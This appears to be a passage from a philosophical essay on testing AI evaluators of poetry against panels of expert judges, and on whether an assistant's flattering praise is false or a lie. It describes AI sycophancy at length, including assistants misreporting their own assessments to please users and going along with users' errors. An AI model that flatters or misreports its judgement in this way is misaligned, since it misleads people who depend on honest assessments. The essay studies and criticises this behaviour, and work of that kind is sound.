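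Karim only presumes that the raters are experts. In the procedure that Sharma and colleagues describe, they are crowd-workers who choose the response they prefer. The procedure doesn't require anyone to check how many sonnets a rater has read, or whether she reread the one she is rating. Even experts may have the wrong expertise, since a chemist who rates chemistry answers very well may know very little about poetry. A crowd also supplied 1,959 of the 4,729 judgements in the Writing Quality Benchmark.

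In his own experiment, Karim asked 117 ordinary people in the United States to rate four models' answers to requests for an explanation of an economic idea, an email to a manager and travel advice. Their ratings of clarity, prose quality and other features were so closely correlated that a single underlying score accounted for 63.2% of the variation. Those he asked to choose a model for its beauty tended to pick one that gave shorter, more direct answers. That preference is reasonable for emails, where good prose is mostly clear prose. But a model that learned about quality from ratings like these would learn little about why one poem is better than another.

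Researchers can choose raters more carefully. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts, some of them poems, from a collection that 11 professional evaluators had scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The evaluators first spent eight hours learning to apply the scoring guide. The two texts in each pair don't differ in obvious ways such as grammar or length, so the evaluators had to notice finer qualities.

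This is much closer to what Hume asked for, but the evaluators' agreement is not quite a joint verdict. They learned to use the same guide, so they may agree partly because of their training. The collection also leaves out any pair on which fewer than two of three evaluators agreed, which are the pairs most likely to show a blameless difference of taste.

Even with well-chosen raters, a model might learn to write what they like without learning to judge as they do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examined two families of small language models before and after the later stages of training, which use example answers and preferences between answers. This training made the models' stories more predictable but barely changed how much the models favoured predictable stories when judging. The result may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger, and predictability is only one feature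 of a story. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model judging stories will prefer the style it has learned to write in.

Training on ratings can also hide disagreement. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues describe gives each response a single score, so a poem that half the raters love and half dislike could get the same score as one they all find fairly good. True judges would have a joint verdict on the second poem and perhaps none on the first, but an assistant that had learned only from the scores could not tell the poet which kind she had written.

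## How could an AI evaluator be tested against a panel of true judges?

If a language model can only predict what true judges would say, we can test it by comparing its predictions with good judges' verdicts. Perfect judges may not exist, so a panel of human experts has to stand in for them. The test proposed here combines Hume's requirements with methods that researchers already use, mostly on work other than poetry, but it is not an existing benchmark.

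### Choosing and checking the panel

The organiser needs ten people with Hume's five qualities. She can't choose them for admiring the right poems, because that would be circular in the way Kivy described. She can ask candidates how much poetry of different kinds they have read, and whether they know any of the poets in the test. A few questions about a difficult poem will show whether they can follow it. To check delicacy, she could replace one word of a good poem with a clumsier one and see who notices. The new word has to be bad enough that most readers would agree it was worse once someone pointed it out.

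Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, chose judges in a similar way for a test of literature reviews (articles that survey the research on a topic). They recruited 105 people, asked about their publications and fields, and gave each person only topics they knew. This method selects for practice and comparison but not delicacy.

The organiser also needs to know whether the judges make the same choices twice. She shows each candidate 20 pairs of poems and asks which poem in each pair is better. A few weeks later, she shows the same pairs with the order within each pair reversed, which exposes anyone who picks whichever poem comes first. A candidate who tossed a coin would repeat about ten choices and have a 0.6% chance of reaching a pass mark of 16. A candidate with an 85% chance of repeating each choice would have an 83% chance of passing. This test is easier than Hodgson's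 test of wine judges, because people may remember what they said about a poem.

### Collecting the verdicts

The judges read the poems without the poets' names and vote before they hear from anyone else. Book prize judges, by contrast, usually talk to each other and often define their own criteria along the way, according to an essay quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). The paper also describes a method from psychology that is much closer to Hume's joint verdict. It counts a work as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is. A 2004 study found very high agreement of this kind about teenagers' poems, stories and essays, though teenagers' work probably varies more in quality than the poems an editor has to choose between.

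Judges should also be able to say that they would accept either poem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In its study of AI systems that rated online comments for toxicity, the usual selection method picked a system that performed 34% worse than the one picked by the paper's own method. Without that option, a six-to-four split between two poems could mean that the ten judges have firm and opposite preferences, or that they all think the poems are about equally good and chose one only because the ballot required it.

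Each judge says which poem she thinks is better, but the AI evaluator has to say which poem good judges would agree is better, or that they would be divided. When the panel splits, the AI can fairly have a preference, since every judge may have one too, but it would be a mistake to present that preference as the joint verdict.

### A hundred pairs of poems

Suppose the panel compares 100 pairs of poems, and at least nine of the ten judges choose the same poem in 60 pairs. The AI names the panel's choice in 51 of those 60, or 85%. The panel splits on the other 40 pairs, but the AI confidently names a winner in 30 of them, so it overclaims in 75% of the split pairs.

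If a verdict is true only when true judges agree on it, "A is better than B" is neither true nor false when the judges split over A and B. But the claim that good judges would agree on A is false, and the AI has made 30 such claims.

One accuracy figure would hide this. The table compares the AI in the example with three others, using three ways of calculating accuracy.

| AI evaluator | Agreed pairs it gets right (of 60) | Split pairs where it names a winner (of 40) | Accuracy if split pairs don't count | Accuracy with half a mark for every split pair | Accuracy with a full mark for recognising a split |
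|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI in the example | 51 | 30 | 85% | 71% | 61% |
| Always names a winner | 51 | 40 | 85% | 71% | 51% |
| Recognises most splits | 51 | 4 | 85% | 71% | 87% |
| Rarely names a winner | 21 | 0 | 35% | 41% | 61% |

The first two ways of calculating accuracy can't distinguish the top three evaluators. Zhao and colleagues used the half-mark method, which gave their AI judge half a mark, regardless of its answer, whenever the experts called a tie or said that both reviews were bad. The last method separates the top three, but it gives the AI in the example the same score as one that rarely chooses one review over the other. The organiser should therefore report the results for agreed and split pairs separately.

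Some tests leave out cases where judges disagree. For *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) considered 1,060 questions about whether an image suited a particular use, such as an exhibition or an advertisement, and kept 301. One of their seven requirements was that a question have a single correct answer. That makes scoring simple, but the test can't catch an AI that claims the judges agree when they don't.

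AI judges have often named a winner when people were divided over which answer was better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports how often an AI judge did so when it compared two chatbot answers. In one collection, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed on a winner and 73.8% of those on which they were divided. In another, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, so it was a little more cautious when people were divided. It named a winner less often when people agreed that the two answers were equally good (42.6% in the first collection), which suggests that it was better at recognising ties than disagreements.

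Better training may reduce the problem. In the same work, models that predict how much people's ratings will vary were all somewhat better than chance at telling pairs that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, while models that predict a single score were slightly worse than chance.

The AI's 85% is hard to judge without a human result to compare it with. The nine-vote rule guarantees that the panel's own members voted with the majority at least 90% of the time on the agreed pairs, so a fairer comparison is an eleventh judge who has no vote and answers the same question as the AI. If she gets 52 of the agreed pairs right and overclaims on 12 of the split ones, the AI is about as good as she is at predicting which poem the panel will choose, but much worse at predicting when the panel will be divided. The organiser would need more than 100 pairs to detect small differences. With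 60 agreed pairs, the AI's true success rate could plausibly be between 74% and 92%.

### Why the poems can't be famous

Hume treats lasting fame as evidence of merit, but famous poems would weaken this test because a model may have read what critics say about them and could repeat those judgments.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories: 50 classics by authors such as Chekhov and Kafka, 30 stories from pulp magazines and 20 written by AI. The model scored each story once from the text alone and once from only the title and author. The average scores were almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.72 out of 5. Wang and Zhou suggest that the model can reach the same assessment by reading closely or by recalling what critics have said. But they acknowledge that the model may associate a well-known story's style with its reputation even without the title. The scores therefore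 can't show how much the model relied on the text, and similar averages don't mean that each story received the same score both times.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, looked for signs that the model DeepSeek R1 recognised any of the 30 passages it rated, using the reasoning it wrote out before rating them. The passages came from six groups, ranging from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. The model named the author or the work in six cases, all from the two most prestigious groups. It immediately identified George Orwell's "Shooting an Elephant" and moved it from journalism, where Moëll had put it, into the top group.

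Moëll also wrote new passages in the styles of five famous novelists. Over five runs, these averaged 7.8 out of 10, against 9.3 for the originals. As Moëll points out, the imitations were also worse writing, so the gap doesn't show how much reputation contributed. But when Moëll spoiled famous passages by simplifying their vocabulary, rhythm, imagery, voice and structure all at once, their ratings fell by an average of 5.6 points, so the model wasn't relying on reputation alone.

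Unpublished poems are a better choice because a model can't have been trained on reviews of them. The organiser must keep the poems and the panel's verdicts private, or later models may be trained on them. Even then, a model may give a new poem a high score because it sounds like a famous one or resembles the model's own style. Unpublished poems also have no history of admiration, so if the panel misjudges one, there is no other evidence to correct the mistake.

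Disguising a published poem is less reliable. *OWL* (2025) tested whether models could identify books from short passages, including some with a character's name masked. Models often identified well-known titles such as *Alice in Wonderland*, but almost never identified less prominent books or passages in translations they hadn't seen. Changing the names in a famous poem may therefore not hide it. The change is more likely to work on an obscure poem, but models are less likely to recognize that poem anyway. A new translation might hide a famous poem, but the judges would then be reading a different poem.

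### Could AI evaluators form a joint verdict of their own?

Finding and checking ten human judges could take months, while an organiser could consult ten AI evaluators in minutes. If the AI evaluators feel nothing, their agreement isn't a joint verdict in Hume's sense, but it might still be good evidence of what true judges would say.

Wang and Zhou report that their two evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, counting scores less than half a point apart as agreement. But both evaluators were GPT-5-mini in different roles, and Wang and Zhou didn't compare either with human experts. They also give conflicting descriptions of whether the second evaluator saw the first one's scores. The result mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself, which the organiser would require of every judge before counting her vote.

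Zhao and colleagues compared two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often experts agreed on which of two literature reviews was better, how often the two models agreed, and how often Qwen3 agreed with the experts.

| Question | Experts with experts | AI with AI | AI with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 86.1% | 74.7% | 60.6% |
| Which covers the research better? | 83.3% | 78.3% | 58.6% |
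| Which has the better structure? | 63.9% | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55.6% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Which suggests better future research? | 55.6% | 73.9% | 62.0% |

The models agreed with each other much more often than Qwen3 agreed with the experts. On the last three questions, they also agreed with each other more than the experts did. Zhao and colleagues think the models shared a bias towards polished writing, though the experts may also have had blameless differences that the models lacked. Experts rated reviews by human authors the most useful, while Qwen3 ranked them eighth out of ten, behind reviews by seven AI systems. Giving the AI judge examples of expert judgements and human writing raised the correlation between its ranking and the experts' from 0.467 to 0.792.

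*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern when models compared replies to hateful posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one model's average agreement was 0.390 with other models but only 0.107 with experts.

AI judges can also miss the same faults in poetry. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars rated 150 poems that three models had written in the style of the Tang dynasty. They gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.53 and Gemma's 3.76, although AI judges had rated the two models almost equally. Gemma's poems broke rules of prosody, and the AI judges collectively failed to penalise them. The panel had only two scholars, but other experts can check whether the poems broke those rules.

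AI judges can also disagree with each other. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, showed four AI judges pairs of critiques of the same photograph, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which would be more useful to the photographer. GPT-4o preferred the critiques by two small models to the human ones in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9% to 12%. All four judges usually preferred the leading models' critiques to the human ones. Limiting the models' critiques to 30–60 words reduced every judge's overall preference for them, so length was part of their appeal.

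The same four judges largely agreed about how similar two critiques were in substance. They apparently understood the critiques similarly but valued them differently. This resembles Shelley's distinction between perceiving a work's features and having a feeling about them, although the judges were assessing critiques rather than the photographs. A poet whose assistant praises her poem can't assume that another company's assistant would agree.

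In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) tried to combine AI judges' reviews of stories into a single report. They dropped one of their three AI reviewers because 93% of its scores were 10 out of 10. The other two agreed only weakly, and another model merged their comments. Merging introduced new mistakes instead of removing old ones. When a separate model checked a sample, it found that 72.9% of the merged comments were faithful to the story, compared with 91.2% and 82.8% of the two reviewers' original comments.

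### When is agreement good evidence?

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved that if each member of a jury is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But if the members tend to make the same mistakes, adding members helps much less.

Suppose two AI judges each match a panel's verdict on 60% of pairs and agree with each other on 75%, roughly as Zhao and colleagues found for overall usefulness. Assume also that nobody calls a tie. When the judges disagree, on 25% of pairs, exactly one of them is right, so each is right alone on 12.5%. Both are therefore right on 47.5% of pairs and both wrong on 27.5%. When they agree, they are right 63% of the time (47.5 ÷ 75), barely better than either judge alone. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 52%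 of pairs, but they would be right 69% of the time when they did.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this problem in GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models judged pairs of chatbot responses for which the researchers already had a preferred answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. These three models are therefore equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, so it was good evidence, but not much better than one model's opinion.

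Larger groups have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. By the same formula, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they contradicted the majority of 100 people 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these tasks.

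Shared training could explain the shared errors, since models learn from much of the same text and developers adjust them in similar ways. If that training teaches every model that ornate writing is good, all ten will praise an overwritten poem, and the poet will learn almost nothing more from all ten than from the first. But neither study establishes the cause. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a common kind of further training, the models' errors became slightly less alike.

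Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. For poems, those examples would have to come from a human panel, so an organiser who wants to rely on AI evaluators still needs some true judges.

### What the panel can't stand in for

Even an excellent panel contains only people alive today. Ten good critics in 1800 might have agreed that Caravaggio was a minor painter, and an AI that matched them would have scored very well. The organiser can partly guard against this by keeping the poems and asking a new panel about them in 30 years. If the new judges reverse some of the old verdicts, she can rescore the AI's original answers. But the poet can't wait that long to decide where to send her poem.

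A panel also can't reliably judge works from cultures that none of its members know well. Hume wants a critic to take up the point of view of a work's intended audience, and ten readers of English verse may not know enough to do this for a Persian ghazal. They could all agree because they missed the same allusions. The selection of works in the test can be just as narrow. The paintings that Hu and colleagues collected, for example, are mainly Western, so a good score on a test drawn from them would be weak evidence about an AI's judgement of Chinese landscapes.

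An AI evaluator is even harder to test on new kinds of work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes the argument that a scoring guide fixes in advance what counts as good, while a creative work may be valuable in a way nobody anticipated. A panel without a scoring guide is more flexible, but an AI trained to match the panel's past verdicts may not be. Zhao and colleagues warn that an evaluator adjusted to experts' current preferences could discourage unconventional work.

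When a form is new, nobody has had much practice with it or many examples to compare, so nobody yet qualifies as a true judge. The organiser can still show the work to her ten readers, but if they disagree, she won't know whether they have a blameless difference of taste or just need to read more work of that kind.

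## Would insincere praise from an AI then be false, and would it be a lie?

Suppose ten good judges read the ordinary poem with the tidy rhymes, and none of them thinks it is masterful. The assistant has already told the poet that it is. If Hume is right about the standard of taste, there is a short argument that the assistant said something false:

1. "This poem is masterful" means that the poem meets the standard, so that true judges would together place it among the best of its kind.
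2. True judges have a joint verdict on this poem.
3. Their verdict is that it isn't masterful.
4. Therefore, what the assistant said is false.

Showing that the assistant also lied takes two more premises:

5. The assistant asserted that the poem is masterful.
6. It believed that this was false.

On the traditional definition of lying, it must also have intended the poet to believe it.

### How the argument can fail

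Someone can deny that "masterful" means anything about true judges. Gracyk probably would, since he thinks verdicts of taste have no truth value for Hume, and most people in Cova's surveys didn't think one side of a dispute about beauty had to be wrong. But what a compliment means depends partly on what the other person wants to know. If the poet has said she is choosing a poem for a magazine, "masterful" is a claim about how hers compares with other poems. If she has shared a poem about her dead dog and asked nothing, the same word may mean little more than "how lovely", and may make no claim that could be false.

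The assistant's low opinion of a poem doesn't prove that the poem is ordinary. True judges may admire it or be divided over it, and the assistant may be as poor a judge of poems as Llama 3.3 was of surprise in short stories.

An assistant doesn't assert everything it writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI doesn't count this as lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Someone who asks an assistant to play an adoring fan likewise can't complain of a lie when it calls her poem masterful, but the poet in our example asked for an opinion.

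The hardest premise to establish is that the assistant believed the poem wasn't masterful. One low rating isn't enough, because a model may give a different rating if the wording of the request changes. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant also left the poem out when choosing ten poems from fifty for an anthology, and predicted that an editor would reject it. A system that does all this has something that works like a belief, at least for the poet's purposes.

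If an AI's ratings and choices vary at random, it has no belief for the praise to contradict. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person who says whatever suits him, without caring whether it is true, is bullshitting rather than lying. "Bullshitting" may describe some AI praise better than "lying" does.

### Ogilby and Milton, or two drafts of one poem

The argument is safest when the praise far exceeds the poem's merit. Suppose an assistant tells a man who writes greeting cards that his verses equal *Paradise Lost*. Good judges of every age and temperament would reject the comparison. Flatterers like strong words such as "masterful", which are easier to refute than milder praise such as "quite good".

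Near ties are different. Suppose the poet asks whether her second draft is better than her first, and ten judges split six to four. The assistant rates the first draft slightly higher, but she has obviously worked hard on the second, so it tells her the second is better. The praise is insincere, but the judges have no joint verdict for it to contradict.

Whether it is a lie depends on what the assistant believes about the drafts. If it wrongly believes that good judges would agree that the first draft is better, it has said something it believes to be false, and on Fallis's definition it has lied. If it knows that they would be divided, it may believe that neither draft is better, and that "the second is better" is neither true nor false. Some philosophers think a statement like that cannot be a lie. The assistant has still misled her about its own rating.

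### Four kinds of praise

When good judges do have a joint verdict, praise can be sincere or insincere, and either kind can be true or false.

| | The praise is true | The praise is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The assistant rates a poem very highly and calls it masterful. Good judges agree. | The assistant rates every neatly rhymed poem very highly, and calls an ordinary one masterful. |
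| **Insincere** | The assistant gives a strange, original poem a low rating but calls it masterful to please the poet. Good judges find it masterful. | The assistant rates a poem as ordinary but calls it masterful to please the poet. Good judges find it ordinary. |

If a lie can be true, the assistant lies in both insincere cases, provided it has beliefs. If a lie has to be false, as the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it, the assistant lies only when it flatters the ordinary poem.

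The poet with the original poem can still complain that, although the praise was true, she had no good reason to believe it, because the assistant would have said the same about a bad poem. Suppose that 5 of every 100 poems people show to assistants are masterful. If an assistant calls all 100 masterful, the chance that any one of them is masterful stays at 5%. If it praises only 4 of the 5 masterful poems and 10 of the other 95, the chance that a poem it praises is masterful rises to 4 in 14, or about 29%.

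### Did it misjudge the poem or misreport its judgement?

In a letter of 1664, Madame de Sévigné tells how Louis XIV showed the Maréchal de Gramont a short poem and asked whether he had ever seen such a silly one. Gramont agreed that it was the most ridiculous he had ever read. The king then revealed that he had written it. Gramont asked to have it back, saying he had read it too quickly.

Nobody at court would have believed that a second reading improved the poem. Gramont presumably kept his opinion and tried to change only what he said. A devoted friend of the poet is different, because affection distorts her judgement and she reports that judgement honestly.

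An AI's praise can be false in two ways. Training may bias the AI's judgement, so that it rates a poem more highly when it knows the poet is asking. Or its judgement may be unaffected, but it misreports what it thinks. Both could produce the same false praise, but only misreporting is insincere, so an AI that reports its biased judgement hasn't lied.

A researcher could try to distinguish insincere praise from biased judgement with three requests. Suppose a model gives the poem 4 out of 10 when nothing indicates who wrote it, but calls it masterful when the poet says it is hers. In a conversation that includes the poet's message, the researcher then asks for a confidential score to pass to an editor. A score of 4 suggests that the model misreported its assessment to the poet, while a score of 9 suggests that knowing she wrote the poem biased its judgement. The test isn't conclusive, because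 the model may fit its confidential score to what it predicts the researcher wants, as Gramont did with the king.

Existing studies have found something like both misreporting and biased judgement. When Sharma and colleagues credited famous poems to the wrong poets, the assistants went along with the error. This looks like misreporting, because they could name the right poets when asked. In Haverals and Martin's study, models changed their reasons for preferring a passage when the labels changed. They had no author to please, so this looks more like biased judgement.

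Training an assistant to report its assessments honestly should help if it misreports them, but not if its judgement is biased, because it will then honestly report an inflated opinion. For biased judgement, a developer could instead have one copy of the model assess the poem without seeing who is asking, and have another copy pass the assessment on.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that in 2025 the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT that was "overly flattering or agreeable", and that it was changing how it used people's feedback, giving more weight to their long-term satisfaction. That change could reduce such praise whether the assistant misjudges a poem or misreports its judgement, because a poet who collects ten rejections after hearing that her poem was masterful will be dissatisfied in the long term in either case.

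### Does flattery only misreport an attitude?

Some philosophers would reject the argument that the assistant's praise was false, because they think praise expresses an attitude and makes no claim about the poem. On this view, insincere praise is like "Congratulations!" from a rival who is secretly furious. His congratulations make no claim that could be false, and their only fault is that they express a pleasure he doesn't feel.

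Unlike the argument from the standard, this view explains why a poet may feel betrayed when she learns that her closest friend privately disliked the poem he praised, even if critics go on to admire it. Her complaint is about the friend and doesn't depend on the quality of the poem.

The view is harder to apply to an assistant that feels nothing, if that is what assistants are like. Such an assistant has no admiration to express, so its praise of *Paradise Lost* would misrepresent its feelings as much as its praise of a greeting card. Yet the poet objects to its praise of her ordinary poem and would not object to the same praise of Milton.

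A defender could reply that the attitude doesn't have to be a feeling. On Gibbard's version, calling something beautiful means accepting a norm that sanctions appreciating it. An assistant might accept such a norm in the limited sense that it would choose the poem for an anthology and advise other people to read it. If it calls the poem masterful but would do neither, it has misreported how it is disposed to act, even if it feels nothing. This also separates the praise of Milton from the praise of the greeting card.

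But if an unfeeling assistant can only predict people's responses, its low rating is close to a forecast that readers won't think much of the poem. The poet could complain that the assistant hid this forecast from her, which is close to saying that it told her something false about how readers would respond.

### "Experienced poetry readers would rate this highly"

An assistant could avoid the dispute about value by making an explicit claim about readers, such as "Experienced poetry readers would rate this highly." If such readers would rate the poem poorly, the claim is false. A realist and someone who thinks "masterful" only expresses a feeling can agree on that.

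The claim is still vague, because "experienced" and "highly" could mean many things. The assistant could instead say that at least seven of ten published poets would give the poem 8 out of 10 or more. Looser wording lets a flatterer avoid saying anything false. "Some readers will love this" is true of almost any poem, even a very bad one, but the poet may take it as a compliment.

Claims like these also make sincerity easier to check. Suppose an assistant tells 50 poets that experienced readers would rate their poems highly, but a panel of such readers rates only 20 of them highly, so 30 of the assistant's claims are false. A researcher can then ask it, in separate conversations that don't mention the poets, how likely each of those 30 poems is to get a high rating. If it usually answers 20%, its praise was probably insincere, but if it usually answers 80%, it seems to have overestimated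 the poems.

A claim about readers doesn't mean the same as "this is masterful". Experienced readers can be wrong, as experienced viewers seem to have been during the long neglect of Caravaggio. The claim also doesn't recommend the poem, and a poet who asks "But what do *you* think?" may feel that the assistant has avoided her question. But the claim gives her roughly what she needs to decide whether to send the poem to a magazine.

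### How much praise is too much?

Nobody seems to have tested AI praise of poems against a panel in this way. The closest work is the June 2026 study of excessive praise by Vennemeyer and colleagues. In that study, another model reads a response sentence by sentence and rates the intensity of each piece of praise from 0 to 1. "That's correct" scores low, and "that's an exceptionally insightful observation" scores high. The sum of these scores, P, is the amount of praise in the response.

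Next, the researchers estimate W, the amount of praise that was warranted. This depends on V, the quality of what the user contributed, and E, the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1:

W = a ÷ (1 + e^(−(b + c × (V − E))))

Warranted praise (W) rises as the user exceeds expectations, but never goes above a. The excess is the model's praise minus the warranted praise (P − W), or zero if the model praised less than was warranted. The formula calculates a separate excess for praise of the person, the process and the result, then takes a weighted sum of the three. The researchers chose a, b, c and the weights to fit human judgements.

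Two of the authors supplied those judgements by labelling 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as excessive or not. They agreed about 93% of the time. In pairs of responses held back for testing, one labelled excessive and one not, the formula gave the excessive response a higher score about 92% of the time. A GPT-5.4 judge did so only 70% of the time.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to label responses without any training in the method. The formula scored 84% against their labels. The teachers agreed only moderately with the authors, averaging 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed with each other at 0.58. People evidently recognise excessive praise but differ on how much is excessive.

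By the formula, 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses about moral reasoning contained excessive praise, compared with 1.3% of those about economics. When the authors labeled a sample of the responses themselves, the gap was smaller, at 29.6% against 3.8%. Either way, the model overpraised people far more often on moral reasoning, where there was no simple answer key.

Excessive praise was more common when the user asked for an opinion, as the poet does. Adding "What do you think?" to what the user had said raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 10.0% to 13.9%.

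The amount of praise also depended very little on how much was warranted. The researchers sorted exchanges with GPT-5.4 into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose almost 200-fold, while the model's actual praise rose only about fourfold. A user could therefore infer little from a warm reply about how well she had done.

### Why excessive praise isn't always false

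Who receives praise partly determines whether it is excessive, but usually not whether it is false. Suppose, for example, that a = 2, b = 0 and c = 5, and that all the praise is about the poem, with a weight of 1. The assistant calls an ordinary poem masterful (intensity 0.9) and says that its rhymes are neat (intensity 0.3), for a total of 1.2.

| Case | V | E | Warranted praise | Praise given | Excess | Does it include a false claim? |
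|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced poet shows the ordinary poem | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.66 | Yes |
| A ten-year-old shows the same poem | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.2 | 0 | Yes |
| A celebrated poet shows a fine poem and gets four accurate compliments of 0.5 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | No |

For the experienced poet, V − E is −0.2, so W is 2 ÷ (1 + e), or about 0.54. The child gets the same reply about the same poem, but the formula gives no excess because she has done much better than anyone would expect. Yet her age doesn't make the poem more masterful. Perhaps people who know her age hear "masterful" as "masterful for a ten-year-old", so the reply might be true for them, but an editor who doesn't know her age won't hear that qualification.

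The celebrated poet gets too much praise. Four compliments in a row may be fawning, but each is accurate, so none misleads her about the poem.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried a version of the formula that considered only the quality of the contribution and ignored who the user was. It matched their labels less well (86% instead of 92%). So when people call praise excessive, they seem to mean more than that it overstates the quality of the work.

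The formula also has no term for what the model believes. An assistant that sincerely overrates a poem and one that knowingly flatters the poet would get the same score for the same reply, so the 41.9% doesn't measure how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 was insincere, let alone how often it lied.

The study covered arithmetic, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning, and pseudo-profound statements from philosophy and business, but no artworks. A poem seems more like a moral argument than a chemistry problem, because poems and moral arguments both lack a simple answer key, so one might expect a high rate of excessive praise for poems too.

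### What developers tell their models about flattery

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid its models to tell even the white lies most people tell to make each other feel better. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI doesn't want the model to reply that it's sure she will. A user can switch the rule off by asking explicitly, but the model may not assume that he wants to. So the model may not call a poem masterful just because the poet obviously hopes for good news.

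OpenAI's rules on sycophancy separate objective questions from subjective ones. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question. OpenAI treats criticism of a user's work as subjective, and wants the model to give constructive feedback rather than be "a sponge that doles out praise". The rules don't settle whether praise of a poem can be false.

OpenAI illustrates this with a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room at 10:30 at night. The reply it approves of calls the poem "a unique and evocative moment", suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The reply it rejects is about as warm, and OpenAI's only stated objection is that it doesn't mention the departure from that pattern, which anyone can check by counting syllables. OpenAI gives no view on whether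 the haiku deserves either reply's praise.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised these rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) paraphrases this more broadly, as a rule against telling people what the model thinks they want to hear. The rule Newsroom America reports is about taking sides on a question, but it extends naturally to praise for a poem.

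In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions "philosophically and practically similar", so OpenAI probably still opposes flattery and white lies, though perhaps in different words. He also quotes OpenAI's criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to information she has overlooked. A poet who would love to hear "masterful" might, on reflection, prefer to hear about the weak third stanza before she sends the poem off. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

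Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful but not dishonest, and it counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a breach of honesty. That would rule out calling a dull poem "really something" as well as calling it masterful. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, mentions an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or a character, which would cover the adoring fan.

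Anthropic has also checked how often Claude flatters people who ask it for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier that assessed, among other things, whether Claude gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas" (quoted in Willison 2026). The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. To assess whether praise was proportional in a conversation about spirituality, the classifier had to estimate the merit of the user's ideas.
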